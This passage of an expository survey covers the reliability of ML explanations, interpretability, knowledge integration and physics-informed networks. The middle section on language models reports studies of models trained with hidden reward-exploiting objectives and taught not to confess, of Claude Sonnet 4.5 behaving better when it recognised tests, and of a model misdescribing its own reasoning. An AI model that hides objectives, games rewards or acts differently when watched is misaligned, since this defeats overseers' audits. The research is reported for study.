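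*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test results depend partly on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. The original tests are therefore better for showing that a convincing map proves nothing than for ranking the methods.

An engineer cares more about whether a map would reveal a shortcut she does not already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on one of these signals only if adding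 the signal to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to the associated class.

The attribution maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, so an engineer who suspected the tag could confirm it. They were much less useful for the blur. For images without the tag, the faulty network's explanations were too similar to a sound network's to give a reliable warning. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting tags that a sound network ignored.

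The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who did not know about the planted signal failed to detect it with any of the three kinds of explanation. For those who did know, the only kind that helped measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance, and it helped only with visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that explanations often do contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people tend not to notice. If so, another program might be able to use the explanations where a person can't.

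Readable models can also fail to help the people who read them. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some participants could see the model's weights. Those who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake, for example about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them, and the disadvantage disappeared in a further experiment when someone pointed out the unusual feature. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments one at a time, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia project had weeks to examine a whole model, which is a better way to use a readable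 one.

The strongest defence of post hoc explanations is that they can help researchers form hypotheses to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding the thing it models. A biologist may use an attribution method to see which genes a network relies on, form a hypothesis about the disease and test it in the laboratory. The explanation can be rough because the hypothesis is tested separately. This is a good argument, and it resembles the philosophers' point that people can trust an opaque output once somebody has checked it. Oh restricts it to openly available scientific models and to explanations that researchers validate for the task, so it does not support using a heat map as evidence that a car will brake.

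### Inside large language models

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the actual computation inside a network instead of approximating its outputs. Researchers have concentrated on large language models, where the internal state at each word is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the list h as a sum of fixed patterns dᵢ, each with a strength aᵢ:

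h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training reduces the error of this approximation while penalising the patterns' total strength, so that only a few patterns are active at once. Researchers then label each pattern, for example "Golden Gate Bridge", by looking at the texts that activate it. They can check the label by strengthening or weakening the pattern and seeing how the output changes. This check is an advance on heat maps because it tests what the pattern does. The approximation is still incomplete, as Rudin would predict.

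In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of patterns in the model estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. So a language model's account of its own reasoning can be a poor post hoc explanation. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

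The same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested inspection more directly by training a language model to have a hidden objective. They gave it documents about supposed flaws in the scoring programs that companies use to train such models, for instance that these programs give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded. Four teams who knew none of this searched the model for anything worrying. Three of them found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, cleverly chosen conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

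The experiment shows that inspectors can find an error without knowing in advance what it is, which they could not do with the heat maps. It is weaker evidence of how much the internal tools contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included the documents from which the model learned about the flaws.

A larger experiment in 2026 gives reason for caution about tools that examine a model's internals. Abhay Sheshadri, Marks and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models had also learned not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent.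 Behaviours were easier to find if a model had learned them from documents rather than from example conversations. The hidden objective in the 2025 experiment came partly from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to find.

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported on their attempts to detect harmful requests from a language model's internal state. A weighted sum of the raw numbers in that state, trained on labelled examples, worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. Detectors built from a few sparse-autoencoder patterns were easier to read but did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds, and the team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. From the argument against black boxes, one would expect the more readable detectors to generalise better.

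Tools for inspecting a model's internals have been more useful for checking the tests themselves. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside the model associated with recognising that a scenario was artificial. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some safety tests. Its good scores had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, which more testing with the same scenarios would not have shown.

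### What a clean inspection is worth

An inspector who finds an error has usually learned something definite, because she can go on to confirm it, as the asthma rule led the researchers to ask the doctors. Finding nothing is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how often the inspection would have found an error that was there. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that inspection never raises a false alarm. If it finds three flaws in four, as in the 2025 experiment, a clean result lowers the chance to

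(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%.

But three successes in four attempts are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 19%. At that rate, finding no flaw lowers the chance that one exists only to about 8%. Flaws that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that arise on their own. These assurances are much weaker than those that aviation and driving require.

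Readable models allow something stronger. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose searching every input a model could conceivably receive for the one where it differs most from a trusted reference, such as an established medical score. For 46 measurements with ten possible values each there are 10⁴⁶ combinations, far too many to try. In an additive model without pair terms, though, each curve contributes separately, so

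max [f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)] = max f₁(x₁) + … + max f₄₆(x₄₆).

A computer can therefore find the highest risk the model can predict by looking up 460 values, and the lowest in the same way. Comparing two decision trees with 50 and 40 branches takes at most 2,000 steps. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues could calculate only limits on the difference, and they left methods tailored to neural networks to later work.

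They treat a large difference as a reason to investigate, since the new model may have learned something useful. A small difference is reassuring only to the extent that the reference is sound. If hospitals had compared the pneumonia model with an older one fitted to the same records, both would have treated asthma as protective, and the comparison would not have flagged it.

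## How prior knowledge enters a model, starting with its data and inputs

Doctors could correct the asthma curve because they knew something the hospital records did not show. Von Rueden and colleagues classify the ways of adding such knowledge to a model by its source, its form and the stage at which it enters.

Prior knowledge can come from the natural sciences, the social sciences, experts' experience, and everyday facts, such as that birds have feathers. It can be expressed as equations, differential equations, logical rules, simulation results, graphs of facts, probabilities, symmetries or direct human feedback. The more formal the knowledge is, the easier it is to use. Engineers can program a braking formula as it stands, but somebody has to decide what "drive with due care" means before a computer can apply it.

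The same piece of knowledge can enter at any of four stages, as the braking formula v²/(2μg) shows.

| Stage | What engineers change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples and inputs | Add simulated stops on wet roads |
| Model structure | The functions the model can represent | Let the network estimate only the grip μ, and calculate the distance from it |
| Training | The loss function | Penalise predictions that disagree with the formula |
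| Final output | The use of finished predictions | Reject any distance shorter than the formula gives |

In the survey, equations most often enter through the loss function, logical rules through the model's structure (as in KBANN) and simulation results through the training data. The stage at which knowledge enters affects what engineers can rely on. If they reject every predicted distance that is too short, none can reach the brakes, provided the car has the right value for μ. Adding simulated examples to the training data only makes such a prediction less likely.

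### Why knowledge can reduce errors

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of one model that engineers fixed before testing it. During training, however, an algorithm chooses among many candidate rules after seeing the examples, and some bad candidates will fit those examples by luck. If H is the set of candidates and |H| their number, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most |H| times the chance for a single rule. Setting |H| × 2 exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds for all the candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

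gap between training error and true error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose a rule for a car has ten yes/no inputs, such as whether there is a pedestrian and whether the road is wet. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and a rule can output yes or no for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.60 between a rule's error rate on the examples and its error rate on new cases, which is too loose to be useful.

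Suppose the engineers know that the right rule joins conditions with "and", such as "pedestrian and on the road and not behind a barrier". In such a rule, each input must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, so only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules are possible, and the limit falls to 0.09. Without that knowledge, they would need nearly 49,000 examples to get the same limit.

The formula gives the same reassuring figure even when the knowledge is false. For example, a fault alarm should sound when exactly one of two sensors reports an obstacle, because disagreement means that one of them is broken. The alarm has ten inputs, the other eight are irrelevant, and all 1,024 situations are equally common. An "and" rule that uses both sensors can sound the alarm in only one of their four combinations, so it misses at least one of the two where the alarm should sound and is wrong at least 25% of the time.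 An "and" rule that ignores either sensor is wrong half the time. More data can't bring the error below 25%, because the candidates are all "and" rules and the right rule isn't one of them.

A program that merely memorises 1,000 error-free examples and guesses elsewhere would do better. Those examples would cover about 62% of the situations, so the program would be wrong about 19% of the time. With 3,000 examples, its error would fall below 3%. False knowledge is worse than none here, though the engineers would get a warning, because even the best "and" rule would also fail on about a quarter of the training examples. They would do much better with a weaker assumption that is true. If they assume only that at most two of the ten inputs matter, 472 rules remain, including the right one, and the limit is 0.07.

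This explains why KBANN's rules helped most when examples were scarce. But the formula assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't explain why knowledge should help a car in its first snowstorm. Knowledge can help there only if it concerns what changes between the old conditions and the new ones.

### Simulated and transformed examples

The easiest way to add knowledge is to transform examples that engineers already have. For instance, they can mirror a street image and keep its label. This assumes that swapping left and right does not change the answer, which holds for a child in the road but not for a sign with an arrow on it. Training on both the original and the mirrored image makes the network more likely to treat them alike, but does not guarantee it.

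Simulations can provide training examples of situations that nobody has filmed. Von Rueden and colleagues describe projects that used simulated city streets in varied weather and light, and physics programs that calculate whether a stack of objects will fall. A simulator's output can serve as the label for a new example. Engineers can also feed that output to the network as an extra input alongside real measurements, as researchers have done for the water temperature of lakes. The network then only has to learn to correct the simulator's errors, which is an easier task, but the correction may not hold in a lake unlike the ones measured.

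Simulated examples also pass the simulator's mistakes on to the model. Developers can use a second network to make artificial images look more real, but this doesn't correct errors in the behaviour they show. If Uber's engineers had simulated pedestrians who crossed only at crossings, a million extra scenes would have taught the software the same false assumption.

### Inputs that stay familiar in a warmer climate

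Climate research directly tests whether prior knowledge can prepare a model for new conditions. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes roughly 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to show individual storm clouds. Researchers train networks on finer simulations to predict how the clouds change the heat and moisture in each box. One such network worked in a climate one or two degrees warmer than the one it was trained on but made large errors at four degrees. The errors remained when researchers made the network obey conservation laws exactly, because those laws do not address what warming changes.

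Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, changed the inputs instead. One input was specific humidity, the grams of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming. If the limit is 20 grams and the air contains 15, it is 75% saturated. After eight degrees of warming, the limit is about 34 grams, and air at 75% saturation contains 26. A network trained on the cooler climate may have had no examples with 26 grams, even though the saturation is the same. The researchers therefore replaced specific humidity with relative humidity, which is this percentage. They also replaced temperature with a measure of how strongly a plume of warm air would rise, and rescaled the heat carried off by evaporation according to how dry the air near the surface was.

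The networks were trained on a simulated ocean-covered planet four degrees colder than a reference climate like today's. They were then tested on an ocean-covered planet four degrees warmer than the reference, and on a cold planet with continents. The table gives their mean squared error. The "regularised" networks also used two standard techniques against overfitting.

| Model trained on the cold ocean planet | Same conditions | Eight degrees warmer | With continents |
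|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Regularised network, original inputs | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Regularised network, rescaled inputs | 198 | 483 | 224 |
| Weighted sum, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |

Rescaling the inputs cut the error in the warm climate by four-fifths but made almost no difference in the training climate, so a test there would not have shown engineers its benefit. The warm climate is harder to predict, and even a network trained there on the original inputs had an error of 362. The rescaled network's error was only about 17% higher, although it was trained without warm-climate data.

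The results for continents are weaker. Ordinary techniques against overfitting achieved most of the improvement, and even a simple weighted sum of the original inputs beat a rescaled network trained without those techniques. In the other direction, from a planet with continents to one without, rescaling raised the network's error from 247 to 312. The rescaling was based on the physics of temperature, and it helped reliably only when temperature changed.

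Choosing the right inputs also took some trial and error. Rescaling temperature seemed to do harm when Beucler and colleagues tested it alone, and helped only once they had rescaled humidity as well. They ranked the options by how well a network trained on the cold climate predicted the reference climate, and kept the warm climate for confirmation. This method requires at least some data from changed conditions. The tests also scored only single predictions, so they did not check whether small errors could build up when the networks run inside a climate model for decades.

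### Facts for language models

A language model's factual knowledge ends with its training text. Developers can add newer facts by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new documents and so changing the weights. The alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the weights alone and puts the facts into the input:

1. A program splits the documents into passages, and a separate network turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.
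2. The same network turns the user's question into a list, and the program finds the passages whose lists match it best.
3. The program places those passages next to the question, and the language model answers with both in view.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared the two methods on three small models. They wrote 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training had ended. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

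| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with rewordings | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Fine-tuning on the articles taught the models little and made Llama 2 worse. It worked better when the training data also included ten rewordings of each passage, which suggests that these models needed training on several versions of a fact to learn it. For all three models, combining fine-tuning with retrieval gave lower scores than retrieval alone. However, the design favoured retrieval because GPT-4 had written the questions from passages in the collection that the program searched, so the collection always contained the answer. Models have changed greatly since 2023, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how current ones would perform.

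A practical advantage of retrieval is that anyone can correct a fact by editing a document. But Wu and colleagues, cited in *FineTuneBench* (2024), showed that models do not reliably follow retrieved information, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

Companies that sell legal research tools have made strong claims for retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to three such tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

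The tools failed in different ways. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of the questions. At most 23% of its responses were accurate and at least 17% were false, so more than two in five of its complete answers were false. A tool can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it rarely gives a complete answer. The researchers tested these products in the first half of 2024, and later versions may perform differently.

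A citation makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can look up the source and see whether it exists and supports the statement. In one answer, Westlaw's tool attributed a claim to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and anyone who looked it up would have found the error.

Checking the cited sources can expose a false claim about them, but not a missing source. Lexis+ AI described the standard for abortion laws from the Supreme Court's *Casey* decision as if it still applied, although the Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A reader who opened *Casey* would find the standard there, and would need the later decision, which the answer did not mention, to discover the mistake. One general reason for such failures, according to Magesh and colleagues, is that retrieval programs mostly look for similar text, but whether a judgment applies also depends on its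 date, its court and any special conditions.

### What KI Wissen delivered

KI Wissen, the German project behind the survey by Wörmann and colleagues, ran from January 2021 to December 2023. It received 17.4 million euros in public funding, according to Automotive Agentur's *KI Wissen* (2023). According to Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024), the 15 partners had a total budget of more than 25 million euros and filed 17 patents, 13 of them Continental's. They worked on detecting partly hidden pedestrians, on complicated lane changes and on situations where a car may have to break a traffic rule.

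The partners' public summaries contain few measurements. Continental gives no performance figures. The research institute fortiss also gives none in its *Case study KI Wissen*, though it concludes that adding knowledge "significantly improves AI’s safety, data efficiency, and interpretability". The engineering company e:fs TechHub built a model of physical causes and effects into training and used it to trace wrong decisions in lane changes, but the abstract of its final report, *KI Wissen*, does not describe how well this worked.

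One experiment funded by the project does give numerical results. In *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022) trained a network to predict where other road users would go in the next few seconds by ranking 415 possible paths. They first used maps to work out which paths would stay on the road, and trained the network to recognise them. They then trained it on recorded movements, starting from what it had learned about roads and letting the recordings override this where they gave enough evidence.

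To do this, the network has to store a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Storing ranges might improve predictions even without any knowledge of roads, so the researchers also tested a network that stored ranges but had not learned from the maps. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the path each network rated most likely and the real path.

| Recorded movements used | Ordinary network | Network with ranges | Network with ranges and road knowledge |
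|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.77 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| Half | 5.47 | 4.61 | 4.30 |
| One-tenth | 6.37 | 6.03 | 5.51 |

Schlauch and colleagues stress that their method competes with an ordinary network trained on twice as many recordings, but the network with ranges and no road knowledge does too (4.61 against 4.77). With all the recordings, road knowledge accounts for only 0.14 of the 0.78 metres gained. This rises to 0.31 metres with half the recordings and 0.52 with a tenth, as expected if knowledge makes up for missing examples.

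Following prior knowledge more closely did not make predictions more accurate. With a tenth of the recordings, a simpler method scored 0.98 for keeping its predicted paths on the road, against 0.85 for the ordinary network, but its average error was slightly larger. All the tests used scenes from the same collection as the training data, so they show that prior knowledge can reduce the amount of training data needed, but not that it helps a network predict paths on unfamiliar roads.

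### Testing whether the model needed the knowledge

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center, another KI Wissen partner, found that the project lacked guidance on which knowledge was worth adding. Grundt, Rakow and colleagues (2025), in *What does AI need to know to drive*, propose a test for this. It starts with a model that fails a safety requirement in some simulated scenarios. Developers add the knowledge, retrain the model and run the new version through the same scenarios with three questions in mind:

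1. Does the new model behave as the knowledge demands?
2. Does it still pass every scenario that the old model passed?
3. Does it now meet the requirement in all of them?

Three positive answers indicate that the knowledge was relevant. If the model conforms to the knowledge but passes no more scenarios than before, the knowledge was probably irrelevant. If the model does not conform, the problem may be how the knowledge was formalised, the network or the training.

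Grundt and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to stop between 2 and 15 metres from an obstacle. The software learned by trial and error and could observe only the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. After training, the car stopped correctly on dry roads but hit the obstacle on wet and icy ones. The researchers then added the road's friction to the software's inputs and varied the friction during training. After a million training steps, the new version passed every test on all three surfaces.

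An intermediate version, with less than half the training, shows that the diagnosis is not always dependable. The researchers report that it kept all the old version's successes, but they also show it failing on dry roads, where the old version had passed. Under their scheme, losing old successes makes it less likely that more training will help, yet more training solved the problem.

The test was better at exposing a misleading proxy. Accident statistics link rear-end collisions to poor visibility, so the researchers trained another version that could observe visibility but not friction. It stopped correctly on icy roads in fog and on dry roads in clear air, but failed on icy roads in clear air and on dry roads in fog. Using the speed of surrounding traffic, which tends to drop in snow, instead of visibility produced the same pattern. Because the test included these unusual combinations,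 it revealed that the model was using visibility as a shortcut.

It is harder to say how much the knowledge of friction itself contributed. Unlike the original, the successful version received a friction reading as an input and was also trained on different surfaces. Training a version on the same surfaces without the friction reading would have separated the two effects.

The simulated physics also contains a mistake. Friction should limit the force of the brakes, but the published equations treat it as a drag added to their full force. The simulated car therefore slows by about 9 metres per second every second on ice, which is more than real tyres could manage on the dry road. On ice with a grip of 0.2, real tyres can slow a car by only about 2 metres per second every second, so the braking formula gives a stopping distance of about 230 metres from 30 metres per second. The simulated cars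 started no more than 100 metres from the obstacle and still passed every test on ice. The researchers designed their test partly to reveal badly formalised knowledge, but it could not reveal this error because they trained and tested the car in the same simulator.

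## Adding knowledge as a penalty during training

Engineers can also add prior knowledge to the loss function, as an extra term that grows when a model's outputs break a law or a rule. The knowledge acts as a soft constraint, meaning that training discourages violations but the finished model can still produce them.

The best-known models of this kind are physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017). A journal version followed in 2019.

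### How a physics-informed network learns

Many laws of physics are differential equations, which state how fast something changes. A simple one is du/dt = u(1 − u), where u is the share of a habitat that a population fills. Growth is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as u approaches 1. Suppose the population starts at u(0) = 0.01. A network takes a time t and outputs an estimate û(t), and its loss is

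(û(0) − 0.01)² + λ × (1/N) Σ [û′(tᵢ) − û(tᵢ)(1 − û(tᵢ))]², summed over N sampled times.

The first term is the data error, and the second is the average squared violation of the equation, weighted by λ. The true solution at the sampled times, called collocation points, doesn't need to be known, because the program only compares the network's slope with the slope the equation requires.

One training step goes like this:

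1. The program picks the collocation points, say 1,000 times between 0 and 10.
2. It runs the network at each of them and calculates both the output and its slope. The slope is exact, because the program applies the chain rule of calculus through the network's layers.
3. It works out the violations. If the output at t = 2 is 0.30 and the slope is 0.10, the equation requires a slope of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the violation is −0.11 and its square is 0.0121.
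4. It averages the squares, multiplies by λ and adds the data error.
5. It nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the total.

Raissi and colleagues tried this on Burgers' equation, which describes a simplified fluid that develops a sharp front. They used 100 known values from the start and the edges, and 10,000 collocation points. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, the network's error was 0.07%. Other settings gave erratic results. With the same 100 values, increasing the collocation points from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the error from 7% to 27%. They acknowledged that no theory guarantees that training finds the lowest possible loss.

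The method can also fill gaps between measurements. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (Teodorescu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates temperatures inside a cylindrical battery. It learned from readings at the surface and core, and from the equation for heat flow between them. In a test using the current from a real hybrid-car drive, its estimates of the core temperature were typically off by 0.12 °C and never by more than 0.45 °C.

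### A tiny loss with a wrong answer

The population equation shows how this can go wrong. Its true solution passes 0.5 at about t = 4.6 and reaches 0.996 at t = 10. But a network that outputs 0 at all times also satisfies the equation exactly, since an empty habitat stays empty. Its only penalty is for missing the starting value by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the loss.

Giving the data error more weight would penalise that answer more heavily, but not the curve û = 0.01e^(−t), which starts at the right value and then shrinks towards zero when it should grow.

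| Curve | Data error | Average squared violation, t = 0 to 10 | Value at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True solution | 0 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Always zero | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinking curve | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |

The true solution still has the lowest loss, but a real network only approximates it. If a network follows the true curve with slope errors of about 0.005, which is 2% of the steepest slope, its average squared violation is 0.000025. That is higher than the shrinking curve's average, even though the shrinking curve is wrong by almost 100% at the end. Extending the calculation to t = 20 makes the problem worse by halving the shrinking curve's average squared violation, because that curve breaks the equation only near the start.

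Zero is a fixed point of this equation, a value at which the population does not change. It is unstable because any population above zero grows away from it. Near a fixed point, the equation requires a slope close to zero, so a flat curve there nearly satisfies the equation even when it leads to the wrong value.

Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022) found this problem in practice in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*. They trained 100 networks at each of many settings to predict a swinging pendulum, which has fixed points hanging down and balanced upright. With a small network and a pendulum released 100° from the hanging position, every run succeeded for 2.5 seconds of motion, 90% succeeded for 5 seconds and none succeeded for 7.5 seconds. A larger network succeeded for 7.5 seconds in every run from 100°, but in only 1% of runs from 175°, which is nearly upright.

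They also simulated a fluid that sheds eddies as it flows past a round object. One network had data for the whole period and reproduced the eddies. Another had data for only the first half-cycle, relied on the equations after that, and settled into a steady flow without eddies. This wrong flow violated the equations less than the correct one (a physics loss of 0.00008 against 0.00021), so choosing the network with the lower physics loss would have given the wrong answer.

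The experiment closest to the population example is in *Stabilizing PINNs* (Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger, 2025). It used the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which also has an unstable fixed point at zero, and a network built to match the starting value exactly. The settings were deliberately difficult. Of 250 ordinary training runs, 2 succeeded and the rest ended up at the unstable fixed point. With an added penalty for resting at unstable fixed points, all 250 runs succeeded. The penalty was less reliable on other equations, and in one predator-prey setting every run failed with or without it. It also requires more prior knowledge, because it uses the system's stability as well as its equation.

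### Other ways that training fails

Fixed points do not explain every failure. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021), the standard early account, tested networks on equations with known solutions, such as one for a wave that travels at a constant speed. For speeds above 10 in the paper's units, the networks' error was nearly 100%. For a substance that reacts and spreads at the same time, the error reached 93%.

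The networks were large enough to represent the right answers, but the penalty made the loss much harder to minimise. Lowering λ made training easier but produced answers that did not satisfy the equation. Krishnapriyan and colleagues cut the errors by a factor of ten to a hundred by training the network on a slow wave and gradually speeding it up, or by training it on one short stretch of time before going on to the next. Researchers have since developed many more remedies, so the 2021 error rates apply to the plain method and not the best current one.

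The plain method still fails on some standard problems. In *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor*, Mousavi, Kadeethum and colleagues (2026) tested it on a steady-state equation where zero everywhere satisfies both the equation and its boundary conditions. The intended solution had a hump with a peak of 0.453, but the network went to zero in all five runs. A loss of exactly zero would not have revealed the mistake, because the network had found a valid solution, though not the intended one.

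They also simulated fluid in a box with a sliding lid. An ordinary PINN finished with an average squared violation of 0.000029 and an error of 98%, while their improved version finished with 0.0000063 and 7%. The ordinary PINN's violation was larger, but still so small that an engineer who saw only that number would have had little reason to worry.

Teodorescu and colleagues trained three kinds of network to predict lithium concentrations in a battery from the current, using the equations but no measured values. Two PINN designs reached a much lower loss than the third design, but their error rose during training. Adding one measured value to each batch of training points steered one of the two towards the right solution, though it remained less accurate than the third.

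### Gains inside and outside the training range

A PINN is trained on points with known values and on collocation points, where training imposes the equation. A test can therefore lie outside the range of the known values but inside the range of the collocation points. Most of the reported successes at extrapolation are of this kind.

For example, Cestero Portu, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained models to predict the next state of a small simulated electricity grid. Their PINN learned only from the grid's equations, at points spread across all the grid's possible states. They compared it mainly with XGBoost, a decision-tree method that learns from examples. Some versions learned from examples across the whole range of states, and others only from recorded runs of automatic controllers. The table gives the mean squared error.

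| Model | Tested on the whole range | Tested on controllers' runs |
|---|---|---|
| PINN, equations imposed on the whole range | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| XGBoost, trained on the whole range | 0.53 | 6.46 |
| XGBoost, trained on controllers' runs | 92.90 | 0.28 |

Cestero Portu and colleagues conclude that the PINN predicts reliably beyond its training domain. The table does not support that, because the PINN was never tested outside the range of its training points. XGBoost was tested outside its training range in the 92.90 result, and it did very badly. On the controllers' runs, XGBoost beat the PINN when it had trained on similar runs. The study does show that engineers with the right equations can cover states for which they have no recordings.

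A test shows whether a PINN extrapolates only if training used neither the data nor the equation in the test range. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) come closer to such a test in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*. They trained networks on times from 0 to 0.5, retrained the last layer on 80 collocation points from 0.5 to 0.8, and tested on 0.8 to 1. They also changed the last layer's activation function.

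| Equation | Plain PINN | With the extra points only | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn (separating alloys) | 20% | 17% | 12% |
| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow water waves) | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| Burgers | 9% | 8% | 6% |

The gains beyond the range are real, but the extra physics accounts for less than half of them. They also depended on some knowledge of the answers, since the researchers decided when to stop the first round of training by comparing the model's output with a conventional solution for times from 0.5 to 0.8.

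In a test on heat flow, the plain penalty did not help. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, trained models on a short period after one end of a rod is heated. They then tested the models' temperature predictions for a time 10% earlier than the earliest training example. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average. A plain PINN scored 0.60, and a plain network without the equation scored 0.82. Just after the training period, where heat flow smooths out errors, the PINN scored 0.97 and the plain network 0.99.

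A modified PINN scored 0.9997 at the earlier time. It took the logarithm of time as its input and had the end temperatures built into its structure. It also imposed the equation on the earlier period, so this was no longer a test outside the times covered by its physics. At a still earlier time, 25% before the first example, it scored 0.96. The other network scored 0.98 there after Yadav and colleagues made several changes, including adding the square root of time as an input because the distance heat spreads is proportional to it. As in the climate experiments, well-chosen inputs helped at least as much as an equation in the loss.

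The largest gains come from models that apply the equation again in each new situation. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, NOVA, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*. NOVA learns most of its network from solved examples, then recalculates the last layer for each new case so that the output fits that case's equation, starting state and conditions at the edges. It learned to predict two reacting chemicals from random starting patterns, and its typical error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046 when the patterns were geometric shapes. The errors of networks trained only on examples grew by orders of magnitude.

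The new shapes were outside the range of the examples, but NOVA had the equation for them, unlike the models it was compared with. Mousavi and colleagues also used the equation to predict outside the training range. They first trained a neural operator, a network that takes the settings of an equation and outputs the whole solution, with a penalty for violating the equation. On the hump problem, its error was 0.15% within the training range but 78% at a setting outside it (the paper also reports this error as 68%). They then used this prediction as the starting point for a new PINN, which they trained on the equation at the new setting, and the error fell to 0.37%.

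So a penalty during training does little for conditions where it wasn't applied. Teodorescu and colleagues say one type of physics-informed operator learns a mapping for one set of similar cases, "not universal physical principles". They say another type, which works with waves of different frequencies, extrapolates better, but they base this on other people's studies.

### The comparison with ordinary solvers

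If engineers know the equation and can impose it in the new conditions, they can usually also solve it with a conventional numerical program, which divides space and time into small steps and calculates one step after another. For example, Mousavi and colleagues checked their 2026 networks for the box with the sliding lid against solutions that conventional methods had produced in 1982. A learned model therefore needs some other advantage, usually speed.

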